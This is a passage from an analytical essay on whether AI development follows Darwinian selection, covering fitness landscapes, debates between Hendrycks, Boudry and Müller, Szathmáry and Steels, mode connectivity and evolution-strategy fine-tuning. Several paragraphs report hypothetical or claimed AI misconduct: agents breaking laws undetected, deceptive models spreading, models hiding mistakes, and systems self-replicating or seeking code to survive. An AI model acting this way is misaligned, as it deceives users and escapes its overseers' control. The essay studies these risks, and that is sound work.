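The covariance is the effect of selection, and it is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term is the average difference between successors and their parents, weighted by the parents' fitness. The equation holds on any landscape, smooth or rugged, so we cannot use it to determine whether gains from selection accumulate. Suppose z is fitness itself, and half the models in a population have a fitness of 1 and half a fitness of 3. If every successor is an exact copy of its parent, the average rises from 2 to 2.5. If every successor is instead a modified copy on a completely random landscape, where variants have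 an average fitness of 2, the average stays at 2. Selection still contributes a gain of 0.5, but modification cancels it, and the gain from selection is cancelled in every later generation too.

Lewontin's wording avoids this problem better than Hendrycks's does. In a 1970 statement of the conditions, quoted in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026), Lewontin required a correlation between parents and offspring in how much each contributes to future generations, which means that fitness itself has to be heritable. Hendrycks requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones, and on a random landscape that resemblance does not make fitness heritable.

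Arthur also explains why too much change at once stops selection from accumulating anything. He generalises natural selection to any system that varies at random, lasts longer in some states than in others, and has a kind of memory, meaning that its present state is about as durable as its recent ones. He illustrates this with a combination lock that has 23 letter wheels and one correct phrase. Spinning all the wheels once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to produce the phrase. Leaving each wheel alone once it shows the right letter would cut that to about a minute and a half, or about ten minutes if the letters had to be found in a fixed order.

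In Arthur's model, the lock can keep most of its correct letters even if they occasionally spin again. If a correct wheel spins again one time in a hundred, the lock settles at about 18 correct letters out of 23. If it spins again one time in ten, the lock settles at between six and seven, and if it spins every time, at about one. A leap that redraws a whole design at random is like spinning every wheel. But an engineer who replaces a network's layout can leave the other working parts of the recipe alone. How much a change disturbs what already works matters more than its size, and a large change by someone who understands the design may disturb little.

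Hendrycks's conclusion may not depend on many changes accumulating. He predicts that companies whose agents follow the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" will generally do better than companies whose agents must never break it, because agents with the looser rule have more options. Someone can introduce this simple difference in a single step. For selection to spread it, it only has to raise fitness on average across the models that carry it. A trait can do this on a fairly rugged landscape, but not on a completely random one, where it helps about as often as it hurts.

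Developers can also push the other way. In an appendix, Hendrycks follows Godfrey-Smith in restating the conditions more precisely, and adds that successors must keep a trait without "developmental bias". I take this term in its ordinary sense, as a systematic tendency for successors to differ from their parents in one direction.

Developers try to create such a tendency when they retrain models to remove bad behaviour. Suppose a fifth of all models are deceptive, and deceptive models spread twice as fast as honest ones. Selection alone would raise their share to a third in one generation. But if developers correct more than 40 per cent of the deceptive successors, the share falls below a fifth. Hendrycks doubts that they can do this reliably, because no training objective selects against every form of deception. He also thinks that developers are under so much competitive pressure that their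 choices amount to natural selection.

### Directed changes and ready-made parts

Boudry and Friederich think foresight and borrowing make AI development less Darwinian, but the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels see them as reasons for alarm. In their *PNAS* paper of April 2026 (abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*), they define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, such systems will be able to inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations.

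The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists several mechanisms from the paper. One is to write what a system learns in use back into the part that gets copied. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on changes they acquire through use. Others are merging the weights of several models and passing on adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train for a particular task and attach to a larger model. In their letter to the journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) endorse the trio's proposal to treat adapters, fine-tuned models and merges as genetic material.

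AI systems could also use code written by others. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes the trio's suggestion that a language model might predict what it needs to survive and replicate, then find and add the code for it. The trio compare this to bacteria, which pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from distant relatives, and to cancers, which exploit developmental programs already in the body's genome.

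These examples show how a large change can be fairly safe. In Fisher's model, large random steps fail because they alter many traits at once without regard to what the organism needs. A bacterium that acquires a resistance gene gains hundreds of letters of DNA in one step, but the gene has already survived selection in another cell, so it is far more likely to be useful than hundreds of random letters. It will work in the new cell only if its effect depends little on the cell's other genes. Programmers aim for the same independence when they write modules that communicate with the rest of a program through a fixed set of commands. Weights have no such boundaries, and developers train an adapter to fit one particular base model. The trio's argument is therefore stronger for the code around a model than for the model itself.

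Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, work out how much directed search could speed evolution up. They imagine a population whose environment is in one of two states in each generation. With probability p, only the individuals that chose action a reproduce, and otherwise only those that chose action b do. The best lineage is one whose members choose a with probability p, so that some of them succeed in either state. A lineage whose members choose a with probability f falls behind the best one in each generation by an expected logarithmic growth of

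p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

If p is 0.7, a lineage with f = 0.6 grows about 2 per cent less per generation than the best one, and one with f = 0.5 grows about 8 per cent less.

In Lo and Zhao's Darwinian case, f never changes within a lineage, and the population adapts only as the best lineage outgrows the rest. If its rivals all have f = 0.5, the best lineage typically needs about 170 generations to grow from one individual in a million to half the population, and about 250 if it starts from one in a billion. In the Lamarckian case, individuals learn from their environment and pass on an improved f, so the population can adapt even if no individual had the right behaviour at the start. In the agent-directed case, individuals also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. Lo and Zhao prove that if learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution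 is the fastest and Darwinian the slowest. Testing more variants always helps, although the benefit levels off on hard problems.

This supports the trio's claim about speed, but only for a landscape with a single smooth peak, which Lo and Zhao's growth formula guarantees. On a rugged landscape, an agent that tests variants close to its current design and keeps the best one would reach the nearest peak sooner and stop there. Lo and Zhao also find that if the test measures the wrong thing, testing more variants brings the population to the wrong behaviour faster.

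### How many generations a dangerous trait needs

Boudry answered the trio in *Domesticated, not feral*, a *PNAS* commentary that condensed his essay calling the Darwin Gödel Machine domesticated. Part of the dispute is about who supplies variation and selection. The trio had argued that anyone can cheaply copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so many users, hobbyists and competitors shape which versions succeed, which they thought looked more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of medieval farmers bred crops and dogs without a central plan, and their differing tastes pulled dog breeds in different directions. If AI users also want different things, selection is less likely to push all models towards the same trait.

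The two sides also disagree about how much cumulative change a dangerous trait requires. Boudry thinks that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must come either from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The trio had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry replies that the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a lineage that selection had been refining in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has no such history.

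In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that Boudry misread their comparison. They meant that people knew how new animal diseases reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. They do not dispute the virus's long history. They argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training, and could help those systems gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, though they accept that this is not yet a consequence of evolution.

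Their reply reduces the role of selection. If training can produce a complex trait all at once, no series of useful intermediates is necessary, and selection only needs to spread the finished trait. A rugged landscape would then be less of an obstacle, as with Hendrycks's lawbreaking agents. But selection would no longer explain how the trait arose, and that explanation is what makes gradual evolution interesting in the case of an eye.

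Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, denies that training produces real deception. He thinks language models reproduce the appearance of deception because they learned from human writing, and that whether a deployed model deceives anyone has no effect on how widely it will spread. The claim about spread seems too strong. As Hendrycks points out, people can adopt a product merely because it appears useful, so a model that hides its mistakes might be copied more than one that admits them.

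Both sides agree that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour. The trio call this "phenotypic" evaluation and warn that it misses rare but catastrophic failures. A fault that occurs in one conversation in a million has only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000 test conversations. Boudry answers that dog breeders relied on such evaluation for millennia. But most puppies were much like their parents, so long experience of the parents was a good guide to the puppies. Years of safe use of one AI model are weaker evidence about its successor if developers make large changes between versions, or if the landscape is rugged, so that small changes can have large effects.

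### Spiro's distribution of fitness effects

None of these arguments is based on measurements of AI's fitness landscape. Spiro (2026) tries to supply some in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*. Biologists can create many mutants of an organism and measure how far each one's fitness differs from the original's. They call the spread of these differences the distribution of fitness effects. Spiro looks for an equivalent in ablation experiments, in which AI researchers remove or alter one component of a model and record how its test score changes. Most of these experiments concern the landscape of recipes, not small changes to existing weights, because researchers usually train the model again without the component.

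Spiro collected 935 such experiments from 161 papers. In 568 of them, researchers removed a component entirely, which lowered the score in 68 per cent of cases, made no real difference in 19 per cent and raised it in 13 per cent. In the organisms he uses for comparison, only 1 to 6 per cent of mutations are helpful. He concludes that the distribution has the same general shape in AI as in biology, and that human foresight only makes helpful changes more common. He infers that the landscape determines the statistics of evolution, with little effect from the method of search.

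The 13 per cent is a poor measure of foresight. Researchers usually remove a component from their own design to show that it was worth including, so they expect the score to fall. When it rises, they learn that the component was making the model worse. The figure therefore reflects how often designers misjudge a component more than how often a deliberate improvement succeeds. Removing a part from a finished design is also not much like a random mutation, because the designers chose the parts to work together and the researchers choose which removals to publish.

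The figure also depends on how the data were gathered. Spiro took 140 experiments from landmark papers by hand, and none of those changes helped. He used a language model, Claude Sonnet, to extract the other 795, of which 15.3 per cent helped. He attributes the difference to the type of experiment, because the hand-picked ones were all removals, while the others included substitutions that improve performance. But if the 140 are all among the 568 removals, then about 17 per cent of the removals that the language model extracted also helped, so the type of experiment cannot explain the gap. Perhaps landmark papers introduce components that really matter. The language model may also have made mistakes, for instance by recording a rise in an error rate as an improvement. Spiro discarded five entries with implausibly large effects, but that would not catch an effect of ordinary size recorded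 with the wrong sign.

The biological data are weaker still. Spiro had measurements of individual mutations for only two of the cases, a virus called VSV and an enzyme from the bacterium *E. coli*. For the others he generated artificial samples from published summary statistics. These include the fruit fly and yeast samples, which match the AI distribution most closely in shape. He acknowledges this problem and bases his main conclusions on the proportions of harmful and helpful changes and on a fitted shape parameter.

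Spiro compares removing a component from an AI model to deleting a large piece of a genome, and changing a setting to a single-letter mutation. In AI, 68 per cent of removals were harmful, but only 51 per cent of setting changes were. The proportions for removals make AI look most like viruses, since 69 per cent of mutations in VSV were harmful. But the VSV researchers changed single letters of the virus's RNA, so on Spiro's account their figure should be compared with the 51 per cent.

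The shape parameter describes how unevenly harm is spread among the harmful changes. A low value means that many changes do almost no harm while a few do a great deal. Spiro's estimate for AI is 0.65, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.72. He writes that this estimate falls within a biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, but it is above that range. The published estimates he cites for particular species are lower, at about 0.4 for fruit flies, 0.3 for mice and 0.2 for humans. If the fitted curves are right, the share of harmful changes that do less than a tenth of the average harm is about half for human mutations, about 31 per cent for fruit fly mutations and 18 per cent for removals in AI. Very mild harm is therefore rarer in the AI data, as one might expect when researchers remove whole parts.

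Spiro's historical evidence has similar problems. He counts 125 named AI architectures between 2012 and 2024, with bursts of new ones in 2017 and 2021, and compares them with the fossil record of animal groups that diversified in bursts. He measures how much the rate of new arrivals varied relative to its average, and gets 0.53 for AI, 0.79 for early trilobites and 2.19 for mammals after the dinosaurs died out. The AI figure is the lowest of the three, not between the other two as he describes it, so new architectures appeared more steadily than either group of animals.

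He also finds 14 features, such as attention (a way for a network to weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others), that different research groups invented three to five times. He admits that researchers read one another's work, so the inventions may not have been independent. If they were independent, they would point to weak epistasis, as successful borrowing does, and so to a smoother landscape than the rugged one Spiro describes.

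### What single changes reveal about ruggedness

Spiro's data consist of single changes, but ruggedness depends on how changes combine. In the NK model, every single change is harmful at the one peak of the smooth landscape (K = 0), and also at each of the many peaks of a completely random landscape. A high proportion of harmful changes therefore suggests that designers are close to a peak, but it doesn't show whether there are other peaks.

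The size of the effects is more informative. With ten genes, a single change reduces fitness by about 5 per cent on average at the peak of the smooth landscape, and by about 25 per cent at a typical peak of the random one. Spiro recorded effect sizes for AI, but when he compares the shapes of distributions he rescales them all to the same spread, which removes the information that bears most directly on continuity. A landscape where typical changes reduce fitness by 1 per cent could match the fruit fly's distribution as well as one where they reduce it by 50 per cent.

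His comparison of larger and smaller changes is better evidence. Changes of setting were harmful in 51 per cent of 213 experiments, neutral in 32 per cent and helpful in 17 per cent. Excluding neutral results, 75 per cent of setting changes were harmful, compared with 84 per cent of removals. On a completely random landscape, the smallest change would be as likely to do harm as the largest, so the difference suggests that the landscape of recipes is at least partly smooth. This isn't conclusive, because settings and components differ in kind as well as in size. Replacements also don't fit the pattern. Spiro treats replacing a component with a simpler one as intermediate in size between the other two kinds of change, but replacements were harmful in 72 per cent of 154 experiments, slightly more often than removals. With so few experiments, that difference could easily be chance.

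The effects vary widely around the average. Extreme effects are much more common among the removals than a bell curve with the same spread would predict. In Mamba, a recent kind of network that some developers use in place of the Transformer, all 23 removals of a component were harmful, but six of the ten minor changes made no real difference. Spiro had predicted that a young design like this would tolerate more changes than older ones, but the overall figures contradict his prediction. They look more like O'Connor's landscape, which has both flat and jagged parts.

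All of these effects are changes in test scores, so Spiro's figures don't measure the link between capability and success. A component that adds 2 per cent to a score may win no users if it also makes the model slow or expensive to run, while one that adds nothing to the score may make the model cheap enough to spread widely.

Researchers would have to remove components in pairs as well as singly to detect ruggedness in recipes. Suppose that removing one component lowers a model's test score by 3 points and removing another lowers it by 4. If removing both lowers the score by 7 points, the two do not interact. If removing both lowers it by only 4, their benefits overlap, but there is still no valley. If removing both raises the score by 2 points, the original design is on a lower peak, and a developer who tests one removal at a time will never find the better design. A design with 20 components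 has 190 such pairs, each needing its own training run. That is feasible for small networks but not for the largest.

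## Whether separately trained networks are joined by paths of low loss

In Spiro's experiments on recipes, each new point on the landscape requires a training run. Exploring the landscape of weights takes much less computation. Given two trained networks with the same layout, a researcher can set every weight to a value between those it has in the two networks and measure the loss without further training. Loss measures error, so this landscape is upside down compared with a biologist's. Good networks lie in low places, and a hill of high loss between two of them corresponds to a valley of low fitness. If such hills surround every good network, each is on its own fitness peak, as on an NK landscape with high K, but if paths of low loss connect them, they are parts of one long fitness ridge.

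### Curved paths

In 2018, two groups, one led by Timur Garipov and the other by Felix Draxler, found paths of low loss between separately trained networks. In early pictures of the loss, each trained network had seemed to sit in its own basin. But as Yao, Zhang and Tian point out in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), these pictures reduce millions of dimensions to two or three, so they can miss such paths. Draxler's group started with the straight line between two networks, inserted a few points along it, and trained those points until the line bent around the region of high loss. Garipov's group used simple curves, or straight segments with a bend between them. Researchers call a well-trained network a mode, and they call the existence of a low-loss path between two of them mode connectivity.

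These first paths connected image classifiers, networks that identify what a picture shows. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) describes a method that moves one layer at a time and finds paths in nine families of classifier, even between networks trained with different settings. Two such networks have very different weights despite similar training procedures, so the region of low loss extends well beyond the networks that a single procedure produces.

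Yao and colleagues extended the search to a diffusion model, which makes pictures of flowers by gradually removing noise, and to a small model that matches photographs to captions. Their algorithm moves a few layers slightly towards the destination, retrains the network until its loss is low again, and repeats. Connecting two diffusion models took 16,400 such steps and 59 hours on one graphics card, and connecting two caption matchers took 77 hours. Accuracy on the training data never fell below 95 per cent along the path between the caption matchers, but it fell to 5 per cent on a path built with Draxler's older method.

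Yao and colleagues took 41 diffusion models from along the path and had each generate 1,000 images. Although the training loss was about the same throughout, images from the middle generally resembled real photographs less than those from the two ends. Capability can therefore fall partway along a path even when the loss stays about the same.

### Straight lines and the loss barrier

A curve can take any shape that training gives it, so finding one shows only that some way round exists. A straight line is a stricter test. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of two networks and L is the loss, the loss barrier between them is

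B = max L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

where the maximum is over all λ from 0 to 1. At λ = ½, every weight is the average of the two networks' values. Some researchers subtract a weighted average of the two losses, which makes little difference when the networks are about equally good.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, measured the barrier between two versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights. One version was trained on a large collection of text, and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. Their perplexities on Wikipedia articles are about 13.4 and 13.0, where perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. Averaging the two versions' weights gives a model with a perplexity of 558.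 The loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so it rises from about 2.58 for the two versions to 6.32 for the averaged model, a barrier of 3.74.

The barrier usually disappears if the two networks share the early part of their training. In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues trained a network for a short time, copied it, and trained the copies separately with the data in different orders. The loss typically stayed low along the straight line between the copies' weights. Models fine-tuned from one base model share far more training, which is one reason developers can often merge them. Networks trained separately from different random starting weights usually have a high barrier between them, even if they perform equally well.

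### A barrier between identical functions

A network with two neurons shows how this can happen. Let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Network A takes a number x and computes

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Network A has two neurons, with input weights 1 and −1. The first responds to positive numbers and the second to negative ones, so the network outputs |x|, the size of x without its sign. Network B has the same neurons in the opposite order, with input weights −1 and 1, so it also outputs |x|. Averaging the two networks gives both neurons an input weight of 0, so the output is 0 for every x.

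At other points on the line, the output is |2λ − 1| times the correct answer. If the loss is the average squared error on the inputs 1 and −1, it is 0 at both ends, 0.25 a quarter of the way along and 1 in the middle. The barrier is 1 even though A and B give the same output for every input. It comes entirely from the order in which the neurons are listed. Swapping B's neurons makes its weights identical to A's and removes the barrier.

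A curved path does not remove this barrier completely. Between A and B, the first neuron's input weight must pass through 0 on its way from 1 to −1. At that point only the second neuron is working, and it can respond to positive numbers or to negative ones, but not both. The network therefore gets at least one of the two inputs completely wrong, so the loss is at least 0.5.

With a third, idle neuron, the network can go from A to B with no loss at any point. The third neuron gradually replaces the first, its output weight rising from 0 to 1 while the first neuron's falls from 1 to 0, so their combined output never changes. The first neuron is now idle, so it can be changed to respond to negative numbers without affecting the network's output. It then replaces the second neuron in the same way. Finally, the second neuron is changed to respond to positive numbers and replaces the third. Large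 networks have many neurons that are only partly needed, which helps to explain why curved paths between them are so common.

They also have far more ways to list their neurons. A layer of ten neurons has about 3.6 million possible orders, and each layer of Pythia-6.9B has 16,384 neurons of this kind. Two separately trained networks will almost never put corresponding neurons in the same places. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) recounts a 2022 conjecture that separately trained networks all lie in one roughly bowl-shaped basin once their neurons are in matching order. Loss would then stay low along the straight line between any two of them.

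Researchers usually test this by pairing each neuron in one network with the neuron in the other whose weights are most similar, reordering one network to match, and measuring the barrier again. The reordering doesn't change what the network does. The method worked in image classifiers, but Kiss, Muntag and colleagues note in *BUMP* (2026) that the first demonstration needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than the standard design.

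### Matching Transformers

Reordering neurons is not enough to join separately trained Transformers by a path of low loss, because Transformers can represent the same function in many more ways. A Transformer represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which each layer reads and adds to. Rotating that list is like turning the grid on a map, which changes every coordinate but moves none of the places. The layers can work just as well with the new coordinates if their weights are adjusted to match.

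Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, took these rotations into account. They first paired up neurons and attention heads, which are the components of a Transformer that determine which other parts of the input to draw on. They then adjusted the rotation to reduce the loss of networks near the middle of the line. In small Transformers trained to classify images, the barrier was 1.69 before matching, 0.45 with reordering alone and zero with rotations. In small language models, the corresponding figures were 4.35, 1.58 and 0.41.

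Li and Shen extended this method to much larger models by transforming both networks instead of one and by allowing further changes inside each attention head that don't alter its output. The table gives their results and those of Theus and colleagues.

| Pair of networks | Source | Barrier before matching | Barrier after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image Transformers | Theus and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.00 |
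| Small language models | Theus and colleagues | 4.35 | 0.41 |
| ViT-L, a large image classifier | Li and Shen | 6.47 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | Li and Shen | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | Li and Shen | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Two models of 1.8 billion weights, trained on different text | Li and Shen | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion weights | Li and Shen | 8.10 | 1.53 |

The two versions of the image classifier ViT-L choose the right label out of 1,000 for about 86 and 83 per cent of pictures. Without matching, the average of the two networks is right for about one picture in a thousand, no better than guessing. After matching, accuracy never falls below 69 per cent on the line between them.

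The language results are less impressive than the barriers suggest. After matching, perplexity along the line between the two versions of Pythia-6.9B starts at 13.2, falls to 9.7 a tenth of the way along, rises to 15.7 in the middle, falls to 9.8 and ends at 13.0. The low points near the ends are probably a side effect of the method. Li and Shen trained the matching on Wikipedia articles and tested it on other articles from the same collection. Rotating a Pythia model's list of 4,096 numbers alone involves about 8.4 million adjustable angles. Adjusting them can't affect the two original models, but it can make the models in between better at predicting Wikipedia text. Measured from the lowest point on the line, the barrier is 0.48 rather than 0.18.

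Mixing matched networks can make them much less accurate on tasks even when it raises the loss only slightly. Li and Shen gave multiple-choice tests to the billion-weight version of Pythia, for which the loss barrier after matching is 0.23. On science exam questions, accuracy fell from 84 per cent for the original model to 64 per cent for the matched mixture. On questions about everyday physical situations, it fell from 71 to 56 per cent, when guessing would give 50. Li and Shen suggest that more matching data, including examples of such tasks, might help.

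### Mixtures of experts and failures to find a line

Some large models contain several smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each one contributes to the output for a given input. Experts, like neurons, can be listed in any order. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, matched the experts first and then the neurons inside them. In small image classifiers, this left about 4 to 11 per cent of the original barrier. Four experts can be ordered in 24 ways, and a poor choice could leave the barrier almost as high as it was without matching.

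But those networks shared all their weights outside the experts. Tran and colleagues put new, randomly initialised experts into an existing Transformer and trained only the experts. The resulting networks are closer to two descendants of a common ancestor than to two models trained apart.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, replaced different amounts of a Transformer with new random weights. When they replaced and retrained only the first attention layer, they reliably found straight paths of low loss. When they replaced the whole network, they found such paths only for small datasets. They found none on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, or on three large collections of text, despite trying many ways to order the attention heads.

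Li and Shen, whose results on ImageNet and Wikipedia seem to contradict this, matched their networks differently. The 2026 paper matches networks by comparing their weights, without measuring the loss in between. Matching by weights alone also failed for Li and Shen: the barrier for ViT-L stayed at about 6.5, and the one for the billion-weight Pythia rose slightly, from 4.60 to 4.75. Most of their improvement came from training the match to reduce the loss. So the barriers that Tran and colleagues found on large datasets may be due more to the matching method than to the landscape.

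It is much harder to show that no line of low loss exists than to find one. A researcher would need to know every way of rewriting a network without changing its function, and prove that no combination of them produces such a line. Some barriers may still be real. Many current language models keep track of word order by rotating parts of each attention head's calculations, and Tran and colleagues proved that this leaves fewer ways to rewrite the head. Two networks may therefore do equally well by methods that no rewriting can make match.

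### The effect of the training method

The training method can also determine which part of the low-loss region a network reaches. AdamW, a variant of Adam, adjusts each weight separately, while the newer Muon adjusts a whole table of weights together so that no single pattern of change dominates. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models of about 30 million weights with each method on five collections of text. After matching, straight lines between models trained with the same method still had barriers of 0.18 to 0.45. When Zhang and colleagues let the line bend once and trained the position of the bend, the barriers fell to between 0.01 and 0.06.

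Zhang and colleagues also connected an AdamW model to a Muon model, using somewhat larger networks whose recipes differed only in the training method. The loss stayed nearly level, at 3.51 at one end, 3.48 at the other, and no more than 3.55 at the points they report in between. At the AdamW end, a few strong patterns dominated the table of weights they examined, and along the path these gradually gave way to the more even spread that Muon produces.

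Zhang and colleagues also proved that this need not be so, by constructing a problem for a network with two neurons in which AdamW's solutions and Muon's lie in separate regions of zero loss. Every path from one region to the other must pass through a loss of at least 0.5, for much the same reason as in the example of |x|. A neuron has to stop responding to one set of inputs before it can respond to another, and there is no spare neuron to respond to the first set in its place. They proved that in sufficiently wide networks with one layer of hidden neurons, the solutions that fit the constraints of a single training method form one connected region. Nobody has proved this for networks as deep as a Transformer, so the evidence for those comes from experiments.

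### Small steps away from a trained network

Gradual selection depends more on the networks one small step away than on those halfway to another network. Kiss and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and matched them in 50 pairs. They found that accuracy on new pictures rises slightly before it falls along the line from either network to its partner. In networks 16 times the standard width, moving a tenth of the way improved accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, or 18 more correct answers out of 10,000. The gain was only 0.05 points in networks four times the standard width and negligible in narrower ones.

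The gain depends on the direction. Kiss and colleagues also moved each of the widest networks the same distance in a random direction. Accuracy changed by an average of −0.002 points, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a typical random step changed the number of correct answers by about five in 10,000. Moving towards a partner whose neurons they had not matched made accuracy slightly worse.

These results suggest that the landscape close to a trained network is very smooth. Accuracy hardly changed when Kiss and colleagues moved as far in a random direction as the distance to the other network, though it dropped sharply somewhere within five times that distance. This neighbourhood would score high on Godfrey-Smith's measure C. But it is also nearly flat, so selection has only very small differences in success to act on. A developer who made random changes and kept the best would mostly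 be choosing between networks whose scores differ by chance. The direction that did help came from another trained network, so finding it took a great deal of earlier optimisation.

### What a level path offers selection

If loss stands in for fitness, a low-loss path is a ridge of roughly equal fitness. Selection doesn't push a population along a level ridge, because no variant on it is fitter than its neighbours, but the ridge can still help the population adapt. RNA molecules, for example, can drift without becoming less fit among the many sequences that fold into the same shape, and some of those sequences may be one mutation away from a better shape. A population on a connected ridge may be able to go round a valley that Wright's populations had to cross by chance.

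Random mutation alone could not realistically follow one of these paths, however. In a network with 30 million weights, a random step typically moves only about 1/5,500 of its length along any chosen direction, and half the time it goes backwards. Suppose the path is straight and 100 steps long. A random walk would typically need about 300 billion steps to cover that distance, and by then it would have strayed more than 5,000 times as far in other directions. Selection would have to keep removing the networks that strayed from the path. The researchers' algorithms avoid this problem because their steps are directed.

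AI developers have those algorithms too, so the paths are better evidence about directed change than about blind mutation. They show that a designer could turn one good network into a very different one through many small changes, without making it much worse at prediction at any stage, but not that anyone would have a reason to. In the example of |x|, moving from A to B gains nothing, since B does exactly what A does. A barrier can hold back adaptation only if there is something better on the other side, and most of these experiments join networks that are about equally good.

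Networks on a level path may still differ in ways that matter to users. Zhang and colleagues tested the models between AdamW and Muon on kinds of text that the models had not been trained on. The models along the path had a lower loss on this text than a weighted average of the two ends, although their loss on familiar text was slightly higher. The path is therefore level only on the data used to find it. Users who work mostly with unfamiliar text might prefer a model from the middle, while users of Yao and colleagues' picture generators would prefer one from either end.

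A straight line between two networks also requires each weight in one to correspond to a weight in the other, which is not the case for networks with different layouts. Theus and colleagues avoided this problem for image Transformers that differed only in width by rewriting the narrower network in the wider one's format without changing its function. They then found a line along which loss stayed low near the wider network but rose noticeably near the narrower one. Li and Shen regard connecting more dissimilar designs as an unsolved problem. No such experiment has measured the loss between an LSTM and a Transformer, so research on mode connectivity provides no evidence about the wholesale replacements that Boudry and Friederich discuss.

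## What small changes to a model do to its behaviour

Most of the experiments on connecting networks measured loss, but users respond to what a model writes. Researchers and companies have made many kinds of small changes to language models, from adding random noise to the weights to releasing routine updates of a commercial product. Most of these changes have mild effects, but a few have drastic ones.

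### Random changes to the weights

Evolution strategies improve a design by testing randomly altered copies of it. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion weights, and needed only 30 copies per generation. Blind search among billions of weights had seemed hopeless, and earlier researchers had used the method on neural networks with at most a few million weights, often with 10,000 or more copies per generation.

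In each generation, they copied the model 30 times and added a different random number to every weight of every copy. The numbers came from a bell curve whose standard deviation, σ, was 0.001 or 0.0015 in one set of runs. They then scored each copy on a task and changed the original model's weights from θ to

θ + (α/30)(Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z₃₀ε₃₀)

Here εᵢ is the noise in copy i before scaling by σ, Zᵢ is how many standard deviations above the average that copy scored, and α sets the size of the step. The update moves the model towards copies that scored above average and away from those that scored below it.

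One task was Countdown, in which the model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic with a few given numbers. Qiu and colleagues compared their method with reinforcement learning, the usual approach, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with both methods allowed the same number of attempts at training problems.

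| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

To see how 30 copies can be enough, suppose that the score rises steadily along one direction in the space of weights and is flat in all the others. A copy's score then depends only on how far its noise moves it in the useful direction, and each generation moves the model by about α that way. Along any other direction, the 30 contributions mostly cancel, leaving a random shift of about 0.18α. After 1,000 generations, the model has moved about 1,000α in the useful direction and only about 6α in a typical useless one. There may be billions of useless directions, so these shifts can add up to a large distance,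 but they don't lower the score if it really is flat in those directions.

The difficulty of blind search therefore depends on how many directions affect the score, which may be far fewer than the number of weights. Fisher's formula gives random changes almost no chance of improving a network of ten billion weights if every weight counts as a separate trait. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which adjusting only 200 numbers, each moving the model along a random direction, gave an older language model 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning on one task.

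Qiu and colleagues suggest another reason for their success. A Countdown answer is either right or wrong, so a model's score may jump up and down as its weights change. Their method responds to the average score of many copies with slightly different weights, which varies more smoothly than any single model's score. They have no direct evidence for this yet. If they are right, the landscape is jagged at a fine scale but slopes steadily at a coarser one, and a search that takes very small steps can miss the slope.

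As in natural selection, the variation is blind, but here the next generation descends from a blend of all 30 copies. Even the failed copies contribute, because the model moves in the opposite direction to their changes, whereas an animal does not inherit the reverse of a mutation that killed its sibling.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried something closer to plain selection. They made up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a model, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and combined those copies' answers to each new question by vote. They did not make a second generation. With 2,000 copies of a 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, this method solved 70 per cent of Countdown problems. Models trained with reinforcement learning or evolution strategies solved about 79 per cent when Gan and Isola also took a vote over 50 answers from each model.

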